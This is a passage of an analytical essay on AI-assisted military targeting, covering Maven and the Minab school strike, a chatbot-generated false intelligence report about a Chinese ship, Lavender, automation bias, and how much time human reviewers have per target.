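### From a detection to a strike

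The main US targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It analyzes data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the system. A Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said that more than 100,000 personnel use it.

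Katrina Manson interviewed people who had worked with Maven and described its screen in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. Once a person decides to fire, the software can send that decision directly to a weapon. One user told Manson that he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

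Accepting a yellow box is supposed to be only the first of several approvals. Under the US Joint Chiefs' doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, intelligence staff check the information behind a target. Planners then confirm that the target still matters and that attacking it would be lawful, and they estimate the harm to civilians. A commander makes the final decision. For a target that may soon move, the staff follow the same steps in much less time.

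Four approvals are little safer than one if everyone relies on the same record. If the record lists a building as a military headquarters, a lawyer who reads it will judge the strike on that basis.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. An NPR broadcast, reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, described the first day as nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003.

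One of the buildings hit that day was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, most of them children. The US has not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026), but a preliminary US military investigation found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence.

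A longer Pentagon investigation remains unpublished, but Bloomberg reported on it in September 2026 after speaking to officials. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes the officials' account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed these changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

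If this account is right, the people who approved the strike were not the ones who knew about the school. The Kenwood gun alert failed in a similar way. Another ten minutes with the same record might not have helped the strike's approver, but one look at a recent image could have.

The role of AI is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, and its sources said that compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI contributed to the mistake. But the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, though no public record shows who approved the strike or how long they spent on it. His view is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a person can make the final decision by accepting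 a bad recommendation.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) also lists old satellite images, staffing cuts and a weakened civilian-protection office among the causes, so its headline overstates AI's role. A paper target list with the same wrong entry could have led to the same strike. Maven may have contributed mainly by making 1,000 strikes in a day possible, which left less time to question each one.

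Palantir later changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

The new check could save a lot of human effort. If it flags 50 of 1,000 targets as doubtful and a team spends 30 minutes on each, that is 25 hours of work, which two teams could finish in a day. But the check has to compare the database with another source, such as new images or analysts' notes, or it will only confirm the old error.

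### The report about a Chinese ship

The second case from the Iran war involved a chatbot and a single target. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (ynet, 2026) relays the details.

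An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

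This account relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war," but that is the source's judgment of what might have happened.

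The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognizable on a screen, and a careful reader might ask where it came from. Once the same claim was in an official format, officers had little reason to treat it differently from the reports they relied on every day. Any confidence figure or warning on the analyst's screen would have protected them only if the analyst had copied it into the report.

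Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. That seems right, and a simple precaution would be for each report to name the original document behind its main claim, so that someone can read the cargo list before launching aircraft.

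Human review worked here, although very late. Officials were considering one unusual operation with obvious risks, and the ship would take time to reach. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile launch in 1983, but Petrov also had only one alarm to consider. Neither case is much evidence of how people review the 700th target of the day.

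### How many minutes per target

The time available for each target depends on how many teams review them. If they work around the clock and divide the targets evenly,

minutes per target = 1,440 × number of teams / number of targets.

For 1,000 targets, one team would have 1.4 minutes per target, 10 teams would have 14 minutes, and 50 teams would have 72 minutes. The US has not published how many teams it used or how long they took, so these figures show only what different staffing levels would allow.

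Each stage of approval has its own time limit. If 50 teams prepare 1,000 targets a day but one commander must approve them all, the commander has 86 seconds per target, with no breaks to eat or sleep. Reviewing rejected targets also takes time. If the commander rejects one proposal in five, approving 1,000 means reviewing 1,250, and the average falls to 69 seconds.

The best-known report of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that allegedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham described it in *"Lavender"* (+972 Magazine, 2024), drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

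The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described its software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure remains an allegation because the officers were anonymous and the military has released no review logs. But the figure is specific and comes from people who said they did the work, and the military gave no alternative figure in its denial.

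| Time per target | Where the figure comes from | Total work for 1,000 targets | Teams needed to finish in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Officer's account of Lavender | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 45 seconds | User's account of Maven | 12.5 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | Same user, without Maven | 33 hours | 2 |
| 30 minutes | Assumed check against a recent image | 500 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | Assumed full review | 2,000 hours | 84 |

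The first three rows may describe only one step in a longer process, so they don't show that anyone chose, checked and attacked a target in 20 or 45 seconds.

The question reviewers ask matters as much as the time they spend on it. Abraham's sources said that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking that the target is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss a male police officer or aid worker whose phone use resembled a militant's, even if the reviewer spent two minutes on the check.

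A large military could staff a proper check of 1,000 targets in a day. The 30-minute version needs 21 teams on duty at any time, or about 250 people with four per team and three shifts a day. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake like Minab and the check catches 80% of such mistakes, catching each one takes 625 team-hours, or 2,500 person-hours. At 157 deaths per mistake, that is about 16 person-hours per life saved.

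The calculation is crude, and one in 1,000 is an assumption based on a single known case. It also treats all the reviewing as work for the first day of the war. Because the US chose when to attack, planners could have checked most fixed sites in the preceding weeks and kept the first day's reviewers free for new information and moving targets.

### Speed, protection and control

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot. He also said that AI could shorten some work from hours or days to seconds, letting commanders decide faster than the enemy could react.

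This is a strong argument when the target is a missile launcher that can fire and drive away within minutes. A 30-minute review could give the launcher time to hit a base full of people. The argument is much weaker for a compound that has been in a database for years. Hitting many fixed sites at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them, has some advantage, but that only requires the approvals to be ready before the strikes begin.

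Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They and Cooper could both be right, because he was describing who has the authority to fire, and they were asking whether that person can learn enough in time to refuse.

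A faster process could still be better for civilians if software spots schools and hospitals that tired analysts miss. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at the company. But in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early US use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Reported harm rose after the US began using the technology, but the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the rise can't be blamed on the software alone.

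### Who follows the machine

A little training in AI may worsen the problem it is meant to remedy. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

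People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and leveled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate what they know. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as highly competent.

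The participants were members of the public identifying pictures, with no lives at stake. They already differed in background knowledge, so the experiment can't show that a course in AI would move someone along the curve. Still, the result is a reason for concern about Maven, which has 100,000 users. Most of them probably know how to operate it but know much less about when it fails. A short course on operating the software could leave them in the worst part of the curve, especially if the instructor mostly praises it.

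It would be better to show trainees the system's mistakes, including outdated records that look normal. Exercises with planted errors should also run long enough for trainees to get bored, as may have happened in Anthropic's test.

### What a better screen can't fix

Even if Maven had the best possible display, with the age of every record in large type and the evidence for and against each target side by side, a reviewer would still need time to read it, someone to call about a doubtful site, and a commander who would accept a delay in approving a target.

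Quotas work against all of these. Some of Abraham's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets in Gaza, and said that on days with too few, the military lowered the score at which a person became a target. Lowering the score adds the least certain cases, so reviewers get more targets and a larger share of them are wrong.

A goal for the number of decisions can act as a quota even if nobody orders it. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, reports a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. It also reports that about 20 people using Maven could roughly match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Even if all 20 did nothing but review targets, each would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. A unit that measures itself by decisions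 per hour will notice when it slows down, but it may never learn how many of its decisions were wrong.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If he is right, commanders created some of the time pressure in Iran themselves by treating the number of strikes as progress.

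Staffing cuts have the same effect as a higher quota. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts a Los Angeles Times interview with Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven. He described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The software makes the shortage harder to correct, because a force that can do the work of 2,000 people with 20 can easily argue against hiring the other 1,980. Those people also knew things about the sites, and some would have updated the records.

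A display can turn a target record yellow when it is two years old, but if 600 of 1,000 records are yellow, reviewers will learn to ignore the color. Someone has to be responsible for ordering new images, looking at them and correcting the database, mostly in peacetime when no one is waiting for the answer. A military could also let records expire, so that a fixed site drops off the target list until an analyst has looked at it again. Commanders would dislike losing targets this way at the start of a war, so they would have a reason to pay for the analysts beforehand.

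The hardest problem may be that a reviewer's unnecessary delays are easier to see than mistaken approvals. Suppose an officer holds 20 doubtful targets for new images and 19 turn out to be valid. The commander sees 19 unnecessary delays that day. If the officer had approved all 20, the one mistake might have come to light months later or never, with the blame spread across everyone who signed. Air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study had similar trouble justifying early intervention. There is no public evidence about how the US military treated officers who held up strikes on Iran, but this imbalance can affect reviewers' decisions even if no one is punished.

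Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, urge lawmakers to question defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers would include how many targets each reviewer handled per shift, how old the records were, and how many targets anyone rejected. As with Claude Code's prompts, a low rejection rate would mean little without testing whether reviewers catch planted errors.
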